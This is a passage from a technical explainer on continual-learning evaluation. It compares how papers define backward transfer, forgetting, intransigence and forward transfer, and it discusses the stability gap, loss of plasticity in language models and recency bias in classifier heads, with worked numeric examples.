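Researchers use "backward transfer" and "forgetting" for several different calculations. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) proposes metrics that reflect the whole of training, not only its end. Its backward transfer measures how much accuracy on each old task has changed since the model first learned it. This change is measured after every later task, and all T(T−1)/2 differences are averaged, where T is the number of tasks. The paper also redefines "accuracy" as the average of all test results on tasks learned so far, including the result for each task just after the model learns it.

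The CLEAR paper cites these definitions but leaves out the subtraction, so its backward transfer is the average accuracy on old tasks. Lin and colleagues say they chose this for simplicity and to match their formula for forward transfer. They report the 76.5% that EWC scored on earlier periods as its backward transfer. Under the original definition of BWT, that figure would mean that later training had raised accuracy on old tasks by 76.5 percentage points.

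Leaving out the subtraction can also reverse a ranking. On CLEAR, GDumb, which retrains from scratch on stored examples, has a backward transfer of 68.9%, compared with 76.5% for EWC. But accuracy on each period just after training on it averaged 66.0% for GDumb and 76.6% for EWC. Subtracting these averages gives GDumb a gain of about three points and EWC a loss of 0.1. The differences are approximate because the averages weight the periods differently, but the order clearly changes. CLEAR's formula ranks EWC higher for its overall accuracy, which is reasonable to reward but is different from transfer.

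Other papers change the number of tasks they divide by. Alyahya and colleagues take the drop from just after learning to the end, as in BWT, but divide by T instead of T−1. This makes forgetting look smaller, because the last task always contributes a drop of zero. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), which uses metrics from the robotics benchmark Continual World, also averages forgetting over all tasks. The change lowers the score by 5% with 20 tasks and by half with two. Servia-Rodriguez, Mascolo and Kwon (2021), in *Knowing when we do not know*, start from Chaudhry's measure but divide by k instead of k−1 after each task k. They then average over all the stages, including the first, when there is nothing to forget.

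*Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) measures forgetting only on the first task. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", which is the original BWT with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The table applies these definitions to the four-task matrix above.

| Name and source | What it averages | Result |
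|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Final accuracy minus accuracy just after learning | −0.200 |
| Backward transfer, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | The same difference, taken after every later task | −0.133 |
| Backward transfer, Lin and colleagues | Accuracy on old tasks, with no subtraction | 0.650 |
| Negative backward transfer, *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* | Accuracy just after learning minus final accuracy | 0.200 |
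| Forgetting, Chaudhry and colleagues | Best earlier accuracy minus final accuracy | 0.233 |
| Forgetting, Alyahya and colleagues | Accuracy just after learning minus final accuracy, divided by T | 0.150 |
| Forgetting, *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* | The same drop, on the first task only | 0.200 |
| Forgetting, Servia-Rodriguez and colleagues | Best earlier accuracy minus current accuracy, divided by k, over all stages | 0.065 |

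The same test results for one model can thus give forgetting scores from 0.065 to 0.233, so a method that scores 0.10 in one paper may forget more than one that scores 0.20 in another.

Some differences between forgetting measures appear only when an old task improves. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) measures forgetting from each task's best score, including the final one, so forgetting can never be negative. If one old task ends ten points below its previous best and another ends ten points above, Chaudhry's measure gives an average of zero, while this version gives five points of forgetting.

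Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues split backward transfer into two scores for a similar reason. "Positive backward transfer" keeps only an overall gain, and "remembering" is 1 minus the size of an overall loss. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a method for analysing malicious code, still uses this split. In the original experiments on CIFAR-100, EWC had a remembering score of 0.98. This means its accuracy fell by an average of about two percentage points, not that it kept 98% of what it had learned. A model whose accuracy fell from 4% to 2% on every task would get the same score.

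Within one paper, dividing by T or by T−1 doesn't affect which method scores best, as long as every method faces the same tasks. The result can change, however, with the earlier score used for comparison or the stages included in the average. The safest way to compare across papers is to recompute the scores from the full matrices, as published in an appendix by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato for their own experiments. Even then, the test condition and the number of tasks have to match.

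All these averages also mix tasks with unequal amounts of later training. In a sequence of six tasks, five follow the first but only one follows the fifth. Alyahya and colleagues deal with this by running the whole sequence twice. They compare performance on each game at the end of the agent's first period of training on it with performance just before the second, after the agent has trained on all five other games.

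### What happens between the tests

The usual matrix has one row per task, so it doesn't show how the model performs partway through a task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted in 2017 that one could test more often and add rows. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested after every weight update. They found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and then partly or fully recovers, which they named the stability gap. Testing only at the end of each task usually misses most of this drop.

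De Lange and colleagues' main experiments used experience replay on four task sequences. Three were class-incremental: Split MNIST, CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, and Split-MiniImagenet, which has 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. The fourth, Mini-DomainNet, was domain-incremental and showed the same 126 classes as clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. They chose the hyperparameters that gave the highest final average accuracy, so they tested replay at its best by the usual standard. To reduce computation, they used 1,000 test images per task for the frequent tests.

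They introduced two metrics for the worst moments. Average minimum accuracy (min-ACC) takes the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time after the model finished learning it, then averages these minimums over the T−1 old tasks. Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) adds the newest task:

WC-ACC = (1/T) a(T,T) + (1 − 1/T) min-ACC.

This is the value at the end of training. During the last task, the current accuracy on that task replaces a(T,T). Final WC-ACC can't exceed ACC if both use the same test images, because an old task's final accuracy can't be lower than its minimum.

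On Split-MiniImagenet, replay ended with an ACC of 32.9%, but its min-ACC was 0.5%. At some point, then, the typical old task had dropped to almost nothing. WC-ACC was 4.1%, nearly all of it from the newest task. How low the minimum appears also depends on how often one tests:

| Min-ACC with replay, in percent | Tested every update | Tested every 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 73.0 | 91.3 |
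| Split CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Split-MiniImagenet | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Mini-DomainNet | 9.6 | 15.8 |

On Split MNIST, less frequent testing misses a drop of 18 points. On Split CIFAR-10, the difference is small on average, but in two of the five runs, testing every 100 updates missed the moment when accuracy on the fourth task fell to zero. Min-ACC scores are therefore comparable only between experiments with the same testing frequency.

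The gap between ACC and min-ACC grows when successive tasks are less alike. De Lange and colleagues trained on three versions of MNIST, rotating the digits a further 10 degrees for each new task in one experiment and 80 degrees in another. With the larger rotation, ACC was 6.6 points lower and min-ACC was 25 points lower (69.2%, compared with 94.3%).

They also found the gap with GEM, LwF, EWC and synaptic intelligence. They left out methods that reserve fixed parts of the network for each task, which prevents forgetting.

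De Lange and colleagues also measured the largest drop within a window of ten or 100 consecutive tests, which doesn't require knowing where one task ends and another begins. In a single-pass version of Split MNIST, accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten updates, while the score at task ends showed only 5% forgetting. (They credit that score to Chaudhry and colleagues, but their formula is the original BWT with its sign reversed.)

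Alyahya and colleagues later used min-ACC and WC-ACC to compare their agent, ARROW, with DreamerV3, which ARROW is based on, and with TES-SAC. Both ARROW and DreamerV3 learn a simulation of each game and practise inside it. Their replay buffers are the same size, but DreamerV3 keeps only recent experience, while ARROW uses half of its buffer for a random sample of everything it has seen. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the level ARROW reaches when it trains on a single game. In the Atari experiments, WC-ACC was positive for ARROW and negative for the other two agents.

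TES-SAC's low forgetting score is misleading, as its negative WC-ACC shows. DreamerV3 reached higher peak performance than ARROW on two of the games while training on them, but lost those skills when the game changed. WC-ACC penalises that loss heavily, but someone who only needs the agent to play the current game might reasonably prefer DreamerV3.

Minimum performance doesn't distinguish a brief drop from a long one. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) instead plots the drop in performance against training steps and computes the area under the curve, so a deep drop that lasts ten steps can count less than a shallow one that lasts a thousand.

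### Why accuracy drops and then recovers

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into a part that improves performance on the new task and a part that preserves performance on the old ones. When a new task begins, the model has usually just finished minimising its loss on the old examples, so the second part is close to zero. The first updates are therefore determined almost entirely by the new task. The second part becomes large enough to restore performance on the old tasks only after these updates have reduced it.

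The two-weight model shows this even when it trains on both examples at every step. After task 1, both weights are 1. In task 2, the correct answer for the input (1, 0) is 0. When task 2 begins, the error on task 1 is zero, so only task 2 affects the weights. Suppose the loss is the sum of half the squared error on each example, and the step size is 0.5. The first step lowers w₁ to 0.5, which lowers the answer to task 1 from 2 to 1.5. Task 1 now has an error too, and its gradient starts to raise w₂. Over the next three steps the answer to task 1 is 1.75, 1.75 and 1.81, and it eventually returns to 2, so a test at the end would find no forgetting.

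The same reasoning applies to EWC, whose penalty has no effect at the first step because the weights haven't moved from their old values. GEM fits this explanation less well. It adjusts any update that conflicts with the gradients on its stored examples, which should prevent the drop, yet its gap on Split MNIST was larger than that of ordinary replay. De Lange and colleagues only partly explain this result.

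A shortage of old examples does not fully explain the gap. When De Lange and colleagues stored all the old examples on Split MNIST, the drop was smaller but did not disappear. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that researchers should therefore study how to optimise the loss as well as which loss to optimise. Most methods try to supply a better loss, but the route that training takes to a good solution also matters.

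Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in agents that balance a pole on a cart. The three tasks have the same physics and rewards, but each transforms the measurements of the pole and cart differently. As new tasks arrived, the agents kept training on all earlier ones, with equal amounts of data from each task. Averaged over 50 runs, all four learning algorithms showed a sharp drop in performance on old tasks after at least one switch.

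Pusch and colleagues then tested whether the drop was unavoidable. They took the weights from before and after training on a new task and tested the agents at points along the straight line between them. For two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along the whole line, although it had dropped sharply during training. So a path without the drop existed, but training didn't follow it. For the other two algorithms, performance also fell along the line, so the experiment doesn't show that a path without the drop always exists. The tasks were also very simple control problems, which they chose so that repeating the experiments would take few resources.

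The benefit of closing the stability gap is less clear. Someone who finishes training a model before releasing it may never encounter the drop, but a system that learns while in use will. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) makes this argument for a method that temporarily changes how strongly units in the network respond. The method reduced the gap both in joint training and with replay, but did not improve final performance as hoped.

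*STABLE* (2026) reports a more lasting benefit. It introduces a new optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. This optimiser pulls the weights back when they drift too far from the old solution, and pulls less strongly once training settles. Models trained with it instead of Adam, a widely used optimiser, retained more on long sequences of image tasks. The results may differ because the models had access to different amounts of old data. A model that can use all the old data can relearn what it lost, so preventing the loss makes little difference by the end, while a model without full access may never recover some of it.

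## How is failure to learn a new task measured?

Two models can finish a task sequence with the same average accuracy (ACC) for opposite reasons. Suppose each trains on three tasks, with these hypothetical scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A, just after learning each task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Learner A, at the end | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Learner B, just after learning each task | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
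| Learner B, at the end | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Learner A learns every task well, then loses about half of what it learned on the first two. Its backward transfer (BWT), the mean change on earlier tasks, is (−0.5 − 0.4)/2 = −0.45. Learner B never learns tasks 2 and 3 properly, but its BWT is zero, so it gets a perfect result on any forgetting score.

Learning accuracy (LA) tells the two apart. It is the mean score on each task just after the model has learned it, which is the mean of the accuracy matrix's diagonal:

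LA = (1/T) Σⱼ a(j,j), with j running from 1 to T.

Learner A's LA is 0.90 and learner B's is 0.60.

### Splitting accuracy into learning and forgetting

The final score on a task is the score just after learning it plus whatever change came later:

a(T,j) = a(j,j) + [a(T,j) − a(j,j)].

Now average both sides over all T tasks. The left side becomes ACC, and the first term on the right becomes LA. The change in brackets is zero for the last task, and over the other T−1 tasks the changes add up to (T−1) × BWT. So

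ACC = LA + ((T−1)/T) × BWT.

For learner A this gives 0.90 − (2/3) × 0.45 = 0.60, and for learner B it gives 0.60 + 0 = 0.60. Readers can therefore calculate LA from any paper that reports ACC and BWT, even if the paper doesn't report LA itself. This only works with the original BWT, because the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues starts from the best earlier score, which can be higher than the score just after learning.

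Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reported ACC and BWT for 20 rotated-digit tasks, after one, two and five passes over each task's 1,000 images. With T = 20, LA is ACC − 0.95 × BWT, which gives the LA columns below.

| Method | ACC, 1 pass | BWT | LA | ACC, 5 passes | BWT | LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 | 0.43 | −0.40 | 0.81 |
| Shared network, separate input layers | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.78 | 0.59 | −0.28 | 0.86 |
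| Separate small networks | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| EWC | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| GEM | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.81 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.91 |

As described in the previous section, fine-tuning forgets more with longer training. The increase already appears after two passes, when its LA is 0.73 and its ACC is 0.49. After one pass, undertraining had hidden how much the tasks interfere. Undertraining also affects the ranking of methods. The network with a separate input layer for each task beats EWC by 21 points after one pass but loses to it by two points after five.

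EWC's final accuracy improves with longer training, but its LA barely changes, so the improvement comes from forgetting less. The separate networks have the lowest LA after both one and five training passes. They probably learn poorly because each has only five hidden units per layer, a twentieth as many as the shared network, but LA alone can't identify the cause of a failure to learn.

The same arithmetic is useful for newer methods that have almost eliminated forgetting. Gradient projection methods allow only weight changes that leave the network's outputs on earlier tasks nearly unchanged. In *BECAME*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested one of these methods, GPM, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and told the model which task each image came from. GPM reached an ACC of 71.8% with a BWT of −0.1 points, while joint training reached 79.5%. Forgetting therefore explains about 0.1 points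 of the 7.7-point gap, and the rest is accuracy that the model never had.

Li and colleagues then trained on each new task a second time without the restriction, and took a weighted average of the two sets of weights. This raised GPM's accuracy to 75.1%. The same procedure raised the ACC of another projection method, Adam-NSCL, from 75.7% to 81.9% on 20 tasks, even though BWT worsened from −3.9 to −4.6 points. LA rose from about 79% to 86%, which outweighed the extra forgetting, so ranking the two models by forgetting alone would have put the less accurate one first.

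### Intransigence

An LA of 0.60 might be poor on handwritten digits and excellent on a hard set of photographs. Intransigence, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced, supplies a standard of comparison:

I(k) = a*(k) − a(k,k).

Here a*(k) is a reference model's accuracy on task k after training on the data of tasks 1 to k together. Lower intransigence is better. If the reference model scores 0.92 on every task, learner A has an intransigence of 0.02 on each. Learner B has intransigence values of 0.02, 0.42 and 0.52, which average 0.32.

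Li and colleagues write a task's final accuracy as its reference accuracy minus its intransigence plus its backward transfer. Averaged over the three tasks, learner A's final accuracy is 0.92 − 0.02 + (−0.30) = 0.60, and learner B's is 0.92 − 0.32 + 0 = 0.60.

Chaudhry and colleagues measured all three quantities on MNIST split into five tasks and CIFAR-100 split into ten. They score intransigence on the last task only, so learner B would get 0.52. In the table, F is average forgetting and I is intransigence. "EWC" is their own version of that method, which needs less memory. RWalk, a method they propose, combines the penalties of EWC and synaptic intelligence and also stores images. In the rows marked "with stored images", the methods keep 10 images per old class on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-100.

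| Method | MNIST: ACC (%) | F | I | CIFAR-100: ACC (%) | F | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Task-incremental* | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 90.3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 44.4 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| EWC | 99.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 72.8 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| *Class-incremental* | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 10.2 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| EWC | 55.8 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 23.1 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 57.6 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 22.8 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
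| iCaRL | 55.8 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 9.5 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning with stored images | 73.7 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 12.9 | 0.64 | −0.30 |
| EWC with stored images | 79.7 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 33.6 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Synaptic intelligence with stored images | 78.7 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 33.6 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| RWalk | 82.5 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 34.0 | 0.28 | −0.06 |

In the class-incremental test on MNIST, EWC has a forgetting score of only 0.08 but an intransigence of 0.77. If the reference model got about 97% on the last pair of digits, EWC got about 20% on that pair and averaged about 65% on the four earlier pairs, so it mostly failed to learn the last pair while retaining much of what it had learned before. iCaRL has the same ACC as EWC, 55.8%, with more forgetting and less intransigence.

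Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the high intransigence to training that never mixes old and new digits. Storing ten images per old class removes much of it. For synaptic intelligence, intransigence drops from 0.80 to 0.05 and ACC rises by 21 points. But forgetting rises from 0.11 to 0.24, so a reader who saw only the forgetting score would think the method had become worse.

Van de Ven and Tolias found the opposite failure with EWC on the same five pairs of digits. Their network scored 20.01%, so it presumably retained only the last pair. The claim that EWC fails on class-incremental MNIST can therefore refer to either of two different results. The two groups used different versions of EWC and different penalty strengths, and they may also have treated the output units of old digits differently. If training on 8s and 9s lowers the outputs of those units, the network predicts the newest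 digits at test time. Otherwise, it can keep predicting old ones. The fine-tuning result in the table fits this explanation, since 38.0% is too high for a network that always answers 8 or 9.

The penalty strength λ also affects the balance between forgetting and intransigence. On MNIST with stored images, raising EWC's λ by a factor of 100,000 cut forgetting from 0.19 to 0.13 and raised intransigence from 0.10 to 0.24. ACC fell only from 80.3% to 79.1%.

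### Better than the reference?

Some of the CIFAR-100 values are negative. Fine-tuning with stored images has an intransigence of −0.30, so it beat the reference by 30 points on the last ten classes. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative intransigence as positive forward transfer, meaning that learning the earlier tasks helped with the new one. But this network averaged only 12.9% over all the tasks, so it probably wasn't drawing on much earlier knowledge.

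Recency bias, the tendency of a sequentially trained head to predict the classes learned last, is a more likely explanation. Suppose the reference chooses among 100 classes without favouring any, and gets 45% of the images in the last ten classes right. A network that nearly always predicts one of those ten classes is effectively choosing among ten options instead of 100, so it might get 75%. Its intransigence is then −0.30, although it may distinguish those ten classes no better than the reference does, and it gets nearly every image from the other ninety wrong. The task-incremental results support this explanation. In that setting, the model chooses only among the ten classes of the task being tested, so favouring recent classes can't help, and fine-tuning's intransigence is slightly positive, at 0.02.

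Changing the reference can also reverse the sign of intransigence. In van de Ven and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a jointly trained model scored about 50% when classifying among all 100 classes, and a separate network for each task scored about 77% when classifying among ten. A learner that scored 70% on the tenth task in a class-incremental test would have an intransigence of about −0.20 against the joint model and +0.07 against the separate network.

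Another problem with a reference trained on all T tasks is that it makes the learner look better than it is. When the learner is tested on its first ten classes, it has only ten classes to choose from, while the reference has a hundred. Chaudhry and colleagues instead train the reference only on the tasks so far. This keeps the number of classes equal and makes intransigence on the first task zero, apart from random variation, but it requires training a new reference for every task. Chaudhry and colleagues accept an approximation where this is impractical, but anyone who uses one should report which model it was.

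### Forward transfer

Forward transfer (FWT) is the effect of earlier tasks on later ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it before the model has trained on the later task at all:

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σⱼ [a(j−1,j) − b(j)], with j running from 2 to T,

where b(j) is the accuracy on task j of a network with random, untrained weights. This makes sense for rotated digits, because a model that has learned to recognise digits at one angle may recognise some at the next. It makes much less sense when each task brings new classes. As Li and colleagues point out, the head can't yet connect its features to the new labels. The backbone might hold excellent features for the new task and the score would still be close to guessing.

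The version in *FreeMOCA* also uses accuracy on tasks the model hasn't trained on, but averages it over all later tasks without subtracting a baseline. In class-incremental tests on two malware datasets, the model had to identify which family a malicious program belonged to. The nine comparison methods all scored 0.0000, and FreeMOCA scored at most 0.0002. In domain-incremental tests on related data, the model only had to classify programs as malicious or not, and the tasks were successive months or years. Every method scored between 0.88 and 0.92. A high score here mainly shows that later programs resemble earlier ones, and guessing alone would score 0.5 if the two answers were equally common.

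Li and colleagues avoid testing an untrained head by first training the model for one pass over the new task's data. This measures how quickly the model learns, which is closer to what most people mean by transfer. But the result depends on the step size and on how much data one pass contains, and it has no baseline showing how well a new network would do after the same pass.

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (Pan, Swaroop et al., 2020) compares the model, once it has finished learning a new task, with a network trained only on that task. This is intransigence with the sign reversed and a single-task reference. The paper's method, FROMP, keeps the network's outputs roughly fixed on a small number of stored examples. It was tested on a sequence that starts with all of CIFAR-10 and continues with five tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. FROMP scored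 +6.1 points on new tasks, while EWC's score of +0.17 was well within the margin of error. Starting with a large task favours high scores, because the small tasks that follow have the most to gain from features learned earlier. On permuted MNIST, FROMP scored −1.9 points, which means that networks trained on single tasks learned them slightly better.

Forward transfer is a net score. If useful features from earlier training add five points and the method's restrictions subtract five, forward transfer is zero.

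A hypothetical model learning the second of two ten-class tasks shows how far the definitions differ. On that task, it scores 0.10 before training on it, 0.50 after one pass through the data and 0.80 at the end of training. On the same task, an untrained network scores 0.10, a network trained only on that task scores 0.76, and one trained on both tasks together scores 0.82.

| Forward transfer according to | Calculation | Result |
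|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Before training, minus an untrained network | 0.00 |
| *FreeMOCA* | Before training, with nothing subtracted | 0.10 |
| Li and colleagues | After one pass | 0.50 |
| Pan and colleagues | After training, minus a network trained only on this task | +0.04 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | After training, minus a network trained on both tasks | −0.02 |

### Losing the ability to learn

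In loss of plasticity, a network becomes worse at learning even when nothing protects the old tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments designed so that forgetting couldn't explain the decline.

The first experiment used pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which allow about half a million different tasks of telling one class from another. A network trained on 1,200 images of, say, cats and houses, going over them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 new images of the same two classes. Then it moved on to another pair. Old pairs were never tested again, so forgetting them couldn't directly lower the score. Later pairs were also no harder than early ones. Networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, at every step size shown, they did at best slightly better than a linear network, which has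 no hidden layers.

The second experiment resembles an ordinary class-incremental benchmark, except that the network kept training on all the images from earlier classes as new ones were added. Dohare and colleagues added the CIFAR-100 classes five at a time. Accuracy would fall anyway as the number of classes grew, so after each addition they compared the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes. At first the old network did better, which suggests that earlier training helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, averaged over 30 runs.

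The old network performed worse than the new one, even though it had by then made 4,000 passes over the data available at each stage and the new one only 200. Dohare and colleagues also found no correlation between when a class arrived and how accurately the network recognised it. If forgetting were the cause, the network would probably be least accurate on the earliest classes.

Like intransigence, this comparison uses a model trained on the tasks so far as its reference, but it covers all the classes instead of only the newest. Recency bias is therefore less likely to inflate the result, because a network that favours new classes loses accuracy on the old ones.

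Learning may fail even when the task doesn't change. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The floor's friction stayed constant, yet performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. The data weren't quite constant, though, because the robot's behaviour determines what it experiences.

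Inside the networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and the rest had become more alike. One remedy, continual backpropagation, gives new random incoming weights to the units that contribute least to the next layer. Their outgoing weights start at zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already computes. On CIFAR-100, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates in the network's 512-unit last layer, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity. A much simpler remedy, a penalty on large weights, kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. It wasn't enough on CIFAR-100, where the standard network already had such a penalty.

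Dohare and colleagues conclude that deep learning "does not work" when learning has to continue, meaning that standard algorithms eventually do little better than shallow networks. This fairly describes the ImageNet results without a weight penalty, but it is much too strong for a 5% deficit on CIFAR-100. They also say that the loss of learning ability may not occur over a small number of tasks. A benchmark with five or ten tasks could therefore miss it, so a good LA on one is poor evidence that a model could keep learning for years.

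### Does scale prevent it?

Those networks were small by current standards, and larger ones seemed to lose plasticity more slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether increasing size prevents this loss in language models. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that turns words into numbers). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English, then Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new English text. The longest runs went through this cycle 48 times.

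One experiment tested a model's ability to learn a new language by copying the model after each cycle, training the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, and then discarding it. The main model never saw any Vietnamese, so the language was equally new to each copy. The measure was the area under the copy's loss curve, and a smaller area means the copy learned faster or better.

Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Larger models improved at first, by more than 1.5% for the largest, because knowing other languages helped. The turning point is therefore where the net effect of further training becomes harmful. A model just past it may still learn Vietnamese faster than it did after its first cycle.

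Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve to these turning points:

N = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of parameters and N is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins. Since the exponent is below 1, making a model ten times larger delays the decline by a factor of only about 6.7. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Those are about 1,800 and 1,300 tokens per parameter, so the larger model reaches the decline sooner relative to its size.

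The prediction goes well beyond the largest model they trained, and two of the eight model sizes fit the curve poorly. The effect was also small enough for differences between languages to obscure it. Training on English always helped with Vietnamese more than training on Japanese did, so they located the turning points using only tests that followed training on languages with similar effects, and smoothed the results. The formula does match two earlier findings by Springer and colleagues (2025), although their models trained on a fixed mixture of text and not on one language at a time. Billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens showed no consistent sign of this.

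To test whether switching languages caused the loss of plasticity, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. All three still lost plasticity, but the 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Sudden changes of task seem to speed up the loss without being its only cause.

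The researchers found no single cause inside the models for the loss of plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, showed no increase in nearly inactive units after the fifth cycle. Neither the size of the weights nor the behaviour of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, consistently tracked the decline.

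Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace part of the problem to the head. During training, the error signal has to pass through the head before it reaches the backbone. Let g be the gap between the correct answer and the model's predicted probabilities, and W the head's weights. The backbone receives Wᵀg, and the ratio

R = mean of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

measures how strongly the head passes the signal on. If training on one subject reshapes W, this ratio can fall for other subjects, and the backbone then learns slowly from them even when its errors are large.

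Researchers trained language models on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed and tested how well later versions adapted to mathematics, programming and general questions. Adaptation became slower and R fell, but neither happened for PubMed text. A plasticity test that used more PubMed text would have missed this decline, which is a good reason to test with an unrelated language such as Vietnamese.

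Putting the original head back before training on the new task recovered part of the lost ability, and resetting the last four layers as well added only a little. Across models, tasks and stages of training, the more a model's R had fallen, the more it tended to gain from the reset, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between R and slow learning, because Ren and colleagues changed the head and saw learning improve. But it doesn't settle how the head causes the slowdown. PubMed training may have given the replaced head a preference for medical wording. The original head lacks that preference, which could give the model an advantage at the start of the new task even if the error signal reached the backbone no more strongly.

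## Does a fall in accuracy mean that knowledge is gone?

Suppose a model's accuracy on its first task falls from 80% to 20% as it learns later tasks. The backbone's features may no longer distinguish the first task's classes, or they may still distinguish them but the head no longer maps them to the right answers. In a class-incremental test, accuracy may also fall because the model now has more classes to choose from. Backward transfer (BWT) and the forgetting measure count all three as forgetting. But improving the head won't help much if the features have lost the information, and protecting the backbone won't help if the problem is in the head.

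*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of how the head can cause a fall in accuracy. If later training only shuffled the order of the features, the old head would multiply each one by the wrong weight. Accuracy would collapse, although the features would still contain the same information.

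### Recency bias

The head scores each class by multiplying the features by that class's weights and adding a constant, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Training on new classes keeps lowering the scores of old ones, which causes recency bias, the tendency to predict the newest classes. According to the survey *Class-incremental learning*, new classes end up with larger weights and higher constants.

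In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu and colleagues measured how much of the lost accuracy was due to the head. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five stages of 20 classes, using distillation and 2,000 stored images. At the end, its predictions were strongly biased towards the newest 20 classes. They then froze the backbone and retrained only the head on the full training set, which raised accuracy over the 100 classes by 20 percentage points. The network was still less accurate than one trained on all the classes together, and they attribute the remaining gap to the features.

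Their remedy leaves the scores of old classes alone and replaces each new class's score o with αo + β, using the same α and β for every new class. Suppose a picture of an otter, an old class, scores 3.0 for otter and 4.0 for beaver, a new class. With α = 0.8 and β = −0.5, the beaver score drops to 2.7 and the model correctly answers otter. Wu and colleagues choose α and β using a small set of held-out images, balanced between old and new classes. These two numbers can't encode what an otter looks like, so any accuracy they restore comes from information the network already had.

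*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) tests the cause more directly. With ordinary training, the model forgot classes roughly in proportion to how long ago it had last seen them. Freezing the head's weights for classes absent from the current task removed much of this bias toward recently seen classes.

Recency bias can be very large in long sequences. For methods that adapt a pretrained backbone, *STABLE* compares the usual linear head with one that picks the class with the nearest prototype. On 100 tasks from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, L2P scored 34.4% with the linear head and 68.6% with prototypes. On CIFAR-100 in 50 tasks, it scored 63.7% with the linear head and 85.3% with prototypes. The difference was larger on the longer sequence for all three methods tested. This is consistent with a bias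 that grows with the number of tasks, but the two sequences also use different images.

Correcting the bias can show which damage is lasting. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) does this for DER++, a replay method that stores the network's scores with each image and trains the network to reproduce them. On CIFAR-100, leaving out the stored scores for classes learned after the image was stored lowered accuracy by 14.9 points. The researchers then corrected each task's scores in a way that couldn't change the network's choice between classes of the same task, and the drop shrank to 1.8 points. Swapping stored scores among the wrong classes that the network had already learned lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, but 4.0 points of that drop remained after the correction.

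### Linear probes

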